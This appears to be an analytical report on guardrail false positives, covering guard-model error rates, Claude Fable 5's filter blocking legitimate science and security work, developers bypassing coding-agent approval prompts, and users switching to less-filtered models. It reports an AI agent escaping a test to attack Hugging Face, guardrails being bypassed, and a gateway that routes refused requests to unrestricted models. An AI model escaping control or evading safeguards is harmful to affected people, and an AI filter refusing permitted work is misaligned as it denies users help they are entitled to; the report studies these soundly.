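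Google's ShieldGemma models and the second version of Meta's LlamaGuard erred far more often by flagging safe material than by missing unsafe material, while three other LlamaGuard models did the opposite. In one error that Wu and colleagues describe, an OpenAI guard model mistook a general question about investment products for a request for unqualified financial advice.

The 14.8% probably overstates how many safe answers honest users would lose, because some of the safe answers in the test were refusals or other replies to harmful prompts. Flagging these replies is still a mistake, but the person who loses the answer was asking for something harmful.

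### Borderline prompts and ordinary traffic

Many researchers measure false positives on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The best-known sets are XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, and OR-Bench, a much larger set made by having LLMs rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones. These prompts are close to the line between safe and unsafe, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong, whereas most everyday requests are far from it.

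Suppose a guardrail blocks 10% of harmless borderline requests and 0.1% of all other harmless ones. If 2% of a company's traffic is borderline, the guardrail blocks about 0.3% of the company's harmless requests, even though it would block 10% of the requests in a benchmark made up only of harmless borderline ones. For a security engineer whose requests are half borderline, the rate would be about 5%.

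Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on both kinds of prompt in *PGuard*. Their own guardrail, also called PGuard, reads the internal signals of the model it protects. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that PGuard and five other guardrails blocked. Alpaca is a set of simple instructions that an LLM generated for training other models.

| Guardrail | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
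|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.6% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.2% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.4% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 0.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| SIREN | 3.6% | 6.3% | 25.8% | 19.1% |
| PGuard (one of six versions) | 0.4% | 7.1% | 14.5% | 12.8% |

All six guardrails blocked a larger share of the borderline prompts than of the Alpaca instructions. Four of the six blocked at least as large a share of WildChat's real conversations as of XSTest. Real users write messier prompts than the ones in Alpaca, and some ask for sexual or violent material. Some WildChat prompts labeled "harmless" may also break the guardrails' rules, in which case blocking them was correct under those rules. A company that tests its guardrail only on clean instructions could easily underestimate its false positive rate tenfold.

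The six guardrails rank differently on the two borderline sets. WildGuard did best on XSTest and YuFeng-XGuard did best on OR-Bench, so a score on only one of these sets is a poor basis for choosing a guardrail.

A threshold set on one kind of text can also block too many harmless prompts of another kind. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a classifier's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the classifier blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench. The prompts in both of these sets looked much more like the ones it had learned to block.

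### Several guardrails at once

Developers often run several guardrails together. If any one of them can block a request, their false positives add up. Three filters that each block 2% of harmless requests will together block between 2% (if they all block the same requests) and 6% (if no two block the same request).

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combinations can do worse than this. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and sent it 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. Without safeguards, the model refused eight. With one safeguard at a time, between 8 and 39 prompts went unanswered, and 60 went unanswered with at least one of the seven. With all seven running together, 83 went unanswered, including 23 that no single safeguard had stopped. In the same setup, the model answered two of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

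The extra refusals probably came from interactions between the safeguards. Two of the seven go beyond filtering and change what the model produces. One adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and the other scrambles a few characters of the prompt, collects several answers and takes a vote. Together they can cause refusals that neither would cause alone. Commercial products use better models and guardrails, so the 83% figure can't be used to estimate their error rates. But a company that tests its guardrails one at a time may badly underestimate how often the whole system refuses.

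Adding a second guardrail lowers the false positive rate if the system blocks only what both guardrails flag. Lin and colleagues had a second guard model review only the answers that PGuard had flagged. PGuard alone blocked 0.215% of harmless Alpaca answers and the second model alone blocked 0.144%, but together they blocked only 0.056%. If their mistakes had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 0.0003%, so the two models make many of the same mistakes. In this setup, the second model cannot catch anything that PGuard misses.

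### Fable 5 and the trouble with averages

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately tuned the model's answer filters broadly, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate, and it counts sessions rather than requests. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and the blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about one blocked exchange in 400.

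A small independent test from the same month, the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that blocking was uneven. The tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice academic test, and sent all 120 to Fable 5. The filter blocked 43 of them (36%). An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

All 43 blocks were in four subjects. The filter stopped all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter stopped none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The tester included virology and computer security as controls, expecting the filter to target them. Without those two subjects, the filter blocked 32 of 90 questions, also 36%.

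The overall block rate of 36% depends heavily on the mix of subjects. Half of the questions came from the four affected subjects, where the filter blocked 72%. If a tenth had come from those subjects, the overall rate would have been about 7%. The test is also too small to give a precise rate for any one subject. In computer security, for example, the filter blocked none of the 15 questions, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 20%.

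Professional testers had similar trouble in June. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The small test had found no blocks in computer security, perhaps because its questions covered textbook knowledge rather than practical security work.

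Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, once with the older model answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on the company's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93% to 56%, a loss of more than a third of the correct answers. A user who looked only at the overall index would therefore underestimate how much the filter affects scientific work.

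Anthropic has since changed the filters, so these June figures describe only the launch version. The news site AInauten reported that Fable 5 returned in July, after a suspension tied to US export restrictions, with stricter safeguards mainly around coding and cybersecurity. The June results on computer security may therefore understate how often the July version blocked such work. Anthropic revised the biology safeguards in August, so the June results for biology are also out of date. Rates also differ between models from the same company. *The Batch* reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* that cybersecurity fallbacks are less common on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

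A company can retune a filter on its own servers at any time without changing the model's name, as the tester behind the MMLU measurement warned. But a downloaded guard model stays the same until someone replaces it, so the results from *TRACE* and *PGuard* should still hold for the versions the researchers tested.

### False blocks per hour of a person's own work

A user does not experience an average over all users or all subjects. The rate they notice is closer to

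false blocks per hour = harmless items checked per hour × false positive rate for that kind of work

If a developer's agent sends 60 actions an hour to a gate that blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, the developer gets about one false block every four hours. With five agents running at once, the same error rate produces more than one an hour. The rate can also vary by subject. In June 2026, a student who asked Fable 5 ten high-school biology questions an hour might have had nearly all of them blocked, while an econometrics student might have had none.

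A gate can produce few false blocks per hour and still have low precision. If it makes one false block every four hours and only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the developer will see about 48 false blocks before the first correct one. At 60 actions an hour, that takes about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Until then, the developer has no direct evidence that the gate is useful.

A team can rarely work out its own hourly rate of false blocks from published figures, but it can measure the rate by logging every block and having someone judge which were wrong. At one false block every four hours, a 40-hour trial would produce about ten. That would give only a rough estimate, because the true average could be anywhere from about five to 18 per 40 hours. Measuring the catch rate would take a much longer trial, because the team might not see a single harmful action in 40 hours.

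## Approval prompts in coding agents and the users who bypass them

Permission prompts raise far more false alarms than any other kind of action gate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have published figures on how users of their coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kiro, respond to these prompts.

### What sets off a prompt

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent must stop before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Claude Code first compares the action with the user's saved rules. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that it checks rules that deny actions, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow actions, and applies the first match. If no rule covers the action, Claude Code shows a prompt and waits. The user can refuse, approve the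 action once or, as Anthropic notes in its security documentation, add a rule that allows it from then on.

Even a small task can need several approvals. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives the example of a failing test, where Kiro would stop before running the tests, before editing the source file and before running the tests again.

Coding agents prompt for approval based on the type of action, whether or not the particular action is dangerous. A command that clears old build files triggers the same prompt as one that deletes a home directory. The user has to tell them apart, usually with little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security, notes that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

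Nearly all approval prompts are false alarms. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have set off a prompt in manual mode. OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied seven of them. If the reviewer made no mistakes, about one prompt in 103 would have been justified, and a developer who spent ten seconds on each prompt would have read for about 17 minutes for every action worth stopping. The reviewer does make mistakes, but it would have had to miss about 65 dangerous actions for even a tenth of the prompts to be justified.

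### Approving without reading

Users respond to all these prompts mainly by approving them out of habit, writing allow-rules broad enough to cover almost any command, or starting the agent in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues describe all three among Codex users. Habitual approval leaves the safeguard on, since the user still sees each prompt, but broad allow-rules and bypass mode switch it off by stopping the prompts from appearing.

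On 25 March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not describe the sample behind either figure, and the introduction of auto mode in March may have changed which users still saw prompts, so the increase does not necessarily mean that users became less careful. Giri and Raina report an approval rate of 97.1% for Kiro over one week.

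A high approval rate is also weak evidence that developers approve prompts out of habit. If only 1% of prompts are for dangerous actions, a developer who read every prompt and judged it perfectly would approve 99% of them.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of approval prompts but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they clearly don't approve everything automatically. But people can reject a plan because they want something changed, and plans that need changes are probably much more common than dangerous commands. In the alarm experiments, most people responded about as often as the alarm was right. By that standard, both rejection rates could be reasonable.

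A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who blocks it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

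Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and may not be a cry-wolf effect. The testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each command appeared. About 83% of testers missed the command even early in a session, when they had seen too few false alarms to explain the misses. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, or they may have had little reason to care.

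The participants were not working on their own code, so they had much less to lose than a developer on a real project, and approving everything was a reasonable way to finish quickly. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the study while announcing that auto mode would replace manual prompts as the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The study is large and its outcome is simple to measure, which makes it good evidence that people can overlook even an obvious danger. But 13.6% may be a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that working developers catch.

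People do much better when they know to look for bad actions and those actions are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught roughly two thirds of them. Only 7% of players approved everything. Many players were too suspicious. Players blocked a command that clears old build output 45% of the time.

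The players did worst with `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project's settings file contains. The log above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server, so most players had probably not read the log closely. Without such a log, even a careful developer could not judge the command from its name.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a preregistered experiment that tested whether different kinds of prompting help. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

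| Who decided when to prompt | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action had a prompt | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant, through rules set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model asked participants to approve all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so 70% of its prompts were justified, compared with 39% when every action had a prompt. The group with the more precise prompts blocked slightly less, though it should have blocked more if false alarms had been making people careless. The experiment was probably too short to show fatigue, since participants spent only about two minutes on the prompts. Some may also have been happy for the agent to do a little extra. Still, the result suggests that fewer, more accurate prompts do not automatically make people more careful.

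Developers' accounts suggest that approving without reading is common but far from universal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who approve without reading may be higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading.

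Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers were somewhat more careful when more was at stake, with 21% often approving access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or outside services. Those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Ignorance of the danger is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these approvals.

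Neither survey used a representative sample. But 59% of the developers in the larger survey used GitHub Copilot's agent mode and about half used Codex, so the habit is probably not limited to Claude Code.

### Broad allow-rules and bypass mode

Anthropic has also published figures for June 2026 on how many Claude Code users stop some or all of the prompts from appearing.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
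| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Many allow-rules are sensible. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests rules for safe, frequently used commands to reduce prompt fatigue, and a rule that lets the agent run a code formatter removes very little protection. An allow-rule can become a form of disuse when it also covers commands the user would have wanted to stop. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any Python script, and a script can delete files or send passwords to a stranger without triggering another prompt.

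Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules allowing Python, Node or similar programs, which have much the same effect. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half had in effect switched off the prompts for shell commands; otherwise, about a quarter had.

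The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command with people who use bypass mode every day. The 25% figure is clearer, but it is a share of sessions, so a fairly small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with the equivalent setting.

The security company UpGuard (2026) independently analyzed the allow-rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. About 14.5% of the files allowed the agent to run any Python script, 14.4% allowed any Node script, and 22.2% allowed it to delete files with any `rm` command. Only 2.6% allowed it to open a shell and run anything.

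Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Deny rules override allow rules in Claude Code, so a developer could allow most commands and still block a few of the most dangerous. But deny rules would not make it safe to allow Python commands broadly, because a Python script can delete files even if `rm` is blocked.

UpGuard's shares may be lower than Anthropic's partly because UpGuard counted files, each of which covers one project. A developer with ten projects might have a broad rule in only one. The files were also older than Anthropic's data, and Anthropic says allow-rules were spreading by about five percentage points every five weeks. On the other hand, developers usually keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most.

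Broad rules sometimes come from the tool rather than the user. When a user repeatedly approves similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and UpGuard notes that the suggested rule may cover a command with any arguments. Parasuraman and Riley's term for this kind of careless design is "abuse".

Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command that began with `python`. One settings file allowed the agent to start another Codex agent with its safeguards off. These users presumably knew the risks better than most because they worked at an AI company.

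*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them (28%), the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear. This does not show that automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows what share of these agents' overall activity ran without prompts. If it was about a quarter, as in Claude Code, automatic approval was about as common in the reports as in overall use.

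How much protection bypass mode removes depends on how well people review prompts. If developers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and those commands are spread evenly across sessions, prompts in every session would stop about 14 of every 100. With a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, they would stop about ten. Careless approval would already have removed most of the protection, and a user who approves everything would lose nothing more by turning the prompts off. If developers instead caught 60%, close to the rate in Yan's experiment, putting a quarter of sessions in bypass mode would let through another 15 of every 100 dangerous commands.

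### False alarms, speed and trust in the agent

Developers may bypass prompts not only because of false alarms but also to work faster or leave an agent running by itself. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode and complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Trębacz and colleagues say that waiting for approval often makes long background sessions impossible.

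*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of code changes ready in the morning. In manual mode, a single approval prompt soon after he left could have held up the work all night. The stories promote auto mode, but the same wish for long, unattended runs could lead other developers to use bypass mode.

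False alarms cause nearly all the waiting, so it is hard to tell whether users bypass approval prompts because they no longer trust them or because the prompts hold up their work. In the Codex snapshot, 713 of the 720 pauses would have been for actions that the reviewer approved. If waiting is the problem, users might keep a gate that made just as many mistakes without delaying them, but if they have lost trust, making it faster would not be enough without also making it more accurate.

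Some users may also bypass prompts because they have come to trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study which found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users did so more often. Experienced users have seen more false alarms but also more sessions in which nothing went wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 82% if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment.

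Some developers also return to manual review when the stakes are high. One engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each command by hand when working on live infrastructure, which suggests he still finds manual approval useful. Developers like him probably skip prompts on ordinary work more because of time and risk than because they have lost trust in the prompts generally.

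## What users do about blocks they cannot switch off

Users cannot turn off an answer filter, because it runs on the provider's servers. After a wrong block, they can reword the request, drop the task or do it by hand, accept an answer from a weaker model, apply for an exemption, or move to a model with fewer restrictions. Moving is the closest equivalent of the bypass mode that developers can use when they are tired of approval prompts, because the filter no longer applies to the work.

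Leaving may not count as disuse as Dzindolet and colleagues define it, because an honest user who leaves loses a good model but little protection.

### Staying with the same provider

Rewording is usually the easiest response, but it does not always work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests to LLMs from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those for help with making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. In one group of requests, rewording cut the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, so most of the requests refused at first would still have been refused after rewording.

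Honest explanations did not seem to help either. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such statements as a trick, because attackers often make them too.

These results are out of date as a guide to refusal rates. The three models date from 2024 and had no separate filter, so the refusals came from the models themselves. The 12.2% is probably also too high, because the researchers counted refusals by searching automatically for typical phrases. In a check of 200 answers, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human judges labelled 35%. But the students' difficulty remains, since a defender asking how an attack works may use the same words as an attacker.

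Other users settle for a weaker model. Fable 5 switches to one by default when its filter blocks a request, and some people choose an older model from the start. The security news site SC Media quotes Krell, of Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails "increasingly block legitimate analysis". Anthropic keeps a customer whose work it can still monitor, but Krell misses out on the newer models' improvements.

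### Complaints about Fable 5

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic released it in June 2026. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had already conceded that the filter was "still stricter than would be ideal".

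Both complaints came from people whose work is close to what the filter is meant to stop, so they are weak evidence about the average user. Suiche's example is still worrying, because any programmer, not only someone with Palmiotti's job, might ask a model to write secure code.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with changes to the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that medical and biology questions would set off 85% fewer interventions and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

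Perla is in a good position to know what those customers want, but his company also benefits when people use several models instead of one. The word "partly" means there are other reasons, which could include price, and customers who want to rely less on Claude may still keep using it. Still, Anthropic's changes suggest that complaints can lead a provider to alter a filter. If the change comes from a better classifier, it need not reduce protection against harmful use.

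The engineer with the one-line security fix published his complaint on 19 November, more than two months after these changes. techtipsy also describes earlier blocks, when he wanted to know whether published attack code could work against his own services. This time he finished the job with "EU-hosted open weights models, such as GLM 5.3". The models confirmed that the flaw existed, helped to fix it and checked that the fix worked. GLM 5.3 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai).

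KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German news article about the post, names only GLM 5.3, although the engineer's wording suggests he may have used more than one model. KIberblick adds that the engineer did not say which Claude model had stopped him, so the post doesn't show how well Fable 5.1's new filters work. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems that the user owns, but a filter checks text, and text alone rarely proves ownership.

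The post received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The score shows that the complaint resonated with readers, but not how many had the same problem or changed models because of it.

### Hugging Face and the "safety penalty"

The best-documented case of users switching models happened during a real attack in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted an LLM to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because it meant submitting large amounts of real attack code.

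The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, on its own computers. The model helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says using LLMs let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first, but a later report, described by Fortune (2026), identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had "refused a large part of that work". The defenders therefore had to work around a filter. The attacker turned out to be an agent running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, OpenAI had turned off its usual safety classifiers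 for the test to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's filters might have caused similar trouble. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, normally has protections designed to block cybersecurity work. An exemption from such protections is of little use in an emergency unless the defender already has it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions, but Hugging Face had already published its account of the attack by then.

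Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, used the Hugging Face case to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to explain an attack, analysts lose time doing the work by hand, while attackers can pick a model that does not refuse. Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. That is plausible, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the length of the delay, and Talos's essay relies on this one incident and includes no refusal rates from its own work. Talos sensibly advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests.

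Talos also suggests several ways to avoid the penalty, including a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends those requests to a less restricted model that the organisation controls. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, which keeps some safeguards in place, this would leave the first model's refusals with no effect, even though the organisation remained the provider's customer. It resembles bypass mode but applies only to requests that the filter blocks.

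Most organisations would find such a switch harder than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as its business, and it had the computers and staff to run one at short notice. Talos notes that buying suitable hardware can take months and that few security teams have the necessary skills. A smaller company in the middle of an attack might have to read the logs by hand.

Commentators drew different lessons from the case. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who said that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that such limits make American models less competitive. A month earlier, the same administration had blocked distribution of Fable 5 after reports that someone had bypassed its guardrails on cyber tasks. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models,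 and advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an attack.

### The form of a refusal

How a model refuses may also affect whether a user comes back. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate answers to potentially harmful questions. Each participant saw eight questions, four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one. For example, someone might ask for classic jokes to include in a coffee-table book or to turn into offensive jokes.

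The researchers compared five kinds of answer:

| Answer | What the participant received |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short "no" |
| Refusal with an explanation | A "no" and the reason for it |
| Redirection | A "no" and an offer of related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable detail, and no mention of refusing |
| Full compliance | A complete answer |

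Participants liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance was their clear second choice, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations helped a little, mostly by making the model seem more open about its decision.

The kind of answer had a large effect on the ratings, while the participant's motive had almost no effect overall. However, people with a malicious motive reacted somewhat more negatively to refusals than people with a harmless one. The strongest predictor was how well the answer matched what the participant had expected. On that evidence, a block might annoy users less if they already knew that the filter covered their subject.

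These ratings are weak evidence of how a blocked engineer would behave. The participants were American crowd workers playing a role, and they lost nothing when the model refused. They rated how willing they would be to use the model again, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone stopped using it. Partial compliance could also be the worst outcome for someone with real work to do. An engineer who gets a vague answer about a security flaw may think the model has nothing better to offer, but after a direct refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

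### How many people leave

The accounts above show that some people move to other models after a block, but they are too few to estimate what share of blocked users do so. Users who reworded their request also had little reason to write about it.

Usage data has a different weakness, in that it does not show why developers chose a model. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.2 rose quickly in the charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But GLM-5.2 also cost less than the leading American models and nearly matched them at coding, so developers could have chosen it for its price without ever meeting a refusal. Download figures for models with their safety training removed would be similarly hard to interpret, because they do not show whether the person downloading was a blocked engineer, a researcher or a criminal.

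A provider could measure the effect much better by comparing users who had just met a false block with users who had not, and counting how many in each group were still active a month later. The two groups would need to do similar work, since security engineers, for example, might leave for other reasons too. A stronger test would be to give a random half of users a more accurate filter and see whether more of them stayed.

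Without such a comparison, a provider can mistake departures for an improvement in its filter. Suppose 5% of a provider's sessions involve security work and the filter interrupts half of those, along with 1% of all other sessions. Overall, it interrupts about 3.5% of sessions. If half the security work then moves to another provider, the figure falls by about a third, to about 2.3%, although the filter has not changed.

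### What leaving costs in safety

A provider can no longer monitor users who switch to another provider or run a model privately. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days as a safety measure, which lets it investigate suspicious activity. Nobody outside Hugging Face had a similar record of what its staff did with GLM-5.2. This hardly matters for honest work, and Hugging Face counted the privacy as an advantage. But if a whole security team moves to a private model, the provider also can't monitor the rare employee who uses that model to attack someone.

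The provider may also learn less about the filter's mistakes, because engineers who leave stop sending the requests it gets wrong. Its developers need those requests to improve it.

The alternative models may have much weaker checks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Zhipu's newer model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple methods got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities highly.

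Organisations take on a risk when they make a weakly safeguarded model such as GLM-5.3 part of their normal equipment. An intruder or a disgruntled employee who gains access to it will have far fewer requests blocked than they would with a filtered model. The weak safeguards do not make it dangerous to an engineer who only wants to repair a product, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from its abilities.

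### When a strict filter is still worth it

These costs may be acceptable if the filter prevents something much worse. Suppose a filter makes a million false blocks a year, each wasting $50 of somebody's time, for a total of $50 million. If it also guards against an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage, it only has to reduce the yearly chance of that attack by half a percentage point to be worth the cost. With these invented figures, a filter that is wrong almost every time it blocks could still do more good than harm.

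Losing honest users barely affects this calculation, but it can change greatly if attackers have an equally good alternative. If four out of five attackers could do the same damage with a downloaded model, the filter would reduce the chance of an attack by only a tenth of a percentage point, and its yearly benefit would fall to $10 million, well below the $50 million cost. The case for a strict filter therefore depends on how much more capable the filtered model is than the unfiltered ones.

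In cybersecurity, that lead has been short. Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models comparable to its Mythos line, with fewer protections, within six to 12 months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived". By their account, the first one, Claude Mythos Preview, had been announced only five months earlier.

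Even a few months' head start can help defenders. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. A strict filter on a public model can give defenders similar time, provided that they have access to something equally capable. The Hugging Face case was troubling because its defenders lacked that access when they needed it.

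Fable 5's filter made attacks considerably harder when it was new. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, attempts to get help with offensive tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute got past the filter for single questions within a few hours and for some multi-step actions after about two days, but it did not complete a long attack from start to finish. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades", because attackers with enough time and money will keep looking for another way in.

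## Static analysis tools and security warnings that users ignored or disabled

People ignored and switched off static analysis tools, which search code for bugs without running it, and security warnings in Windows and web browsers long before LLM guardrails existed. These are the closest earlier cases. They resemble action gates more than cockpit alarms do, because they are software and users can often get past them with a click or a setting. Companies also recorded how people responded in daily use, sometimes over millions of warnings, whereas the laboratory alarm studies covered a few hundred volunteers for about an hour.

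### Bug reports that developers stop believing

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe what they learned from selling Coverity, a static analysis tool with about 700 customers. In their experience, a tool easily caused problems when more than 30% of its reports were false. Developers ignored the tool and missed the real bugs among the false ones. They also began to dismiss complicated reports as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% false reports from its established checks, and it usually chose fewer false positives over finding more bugs.

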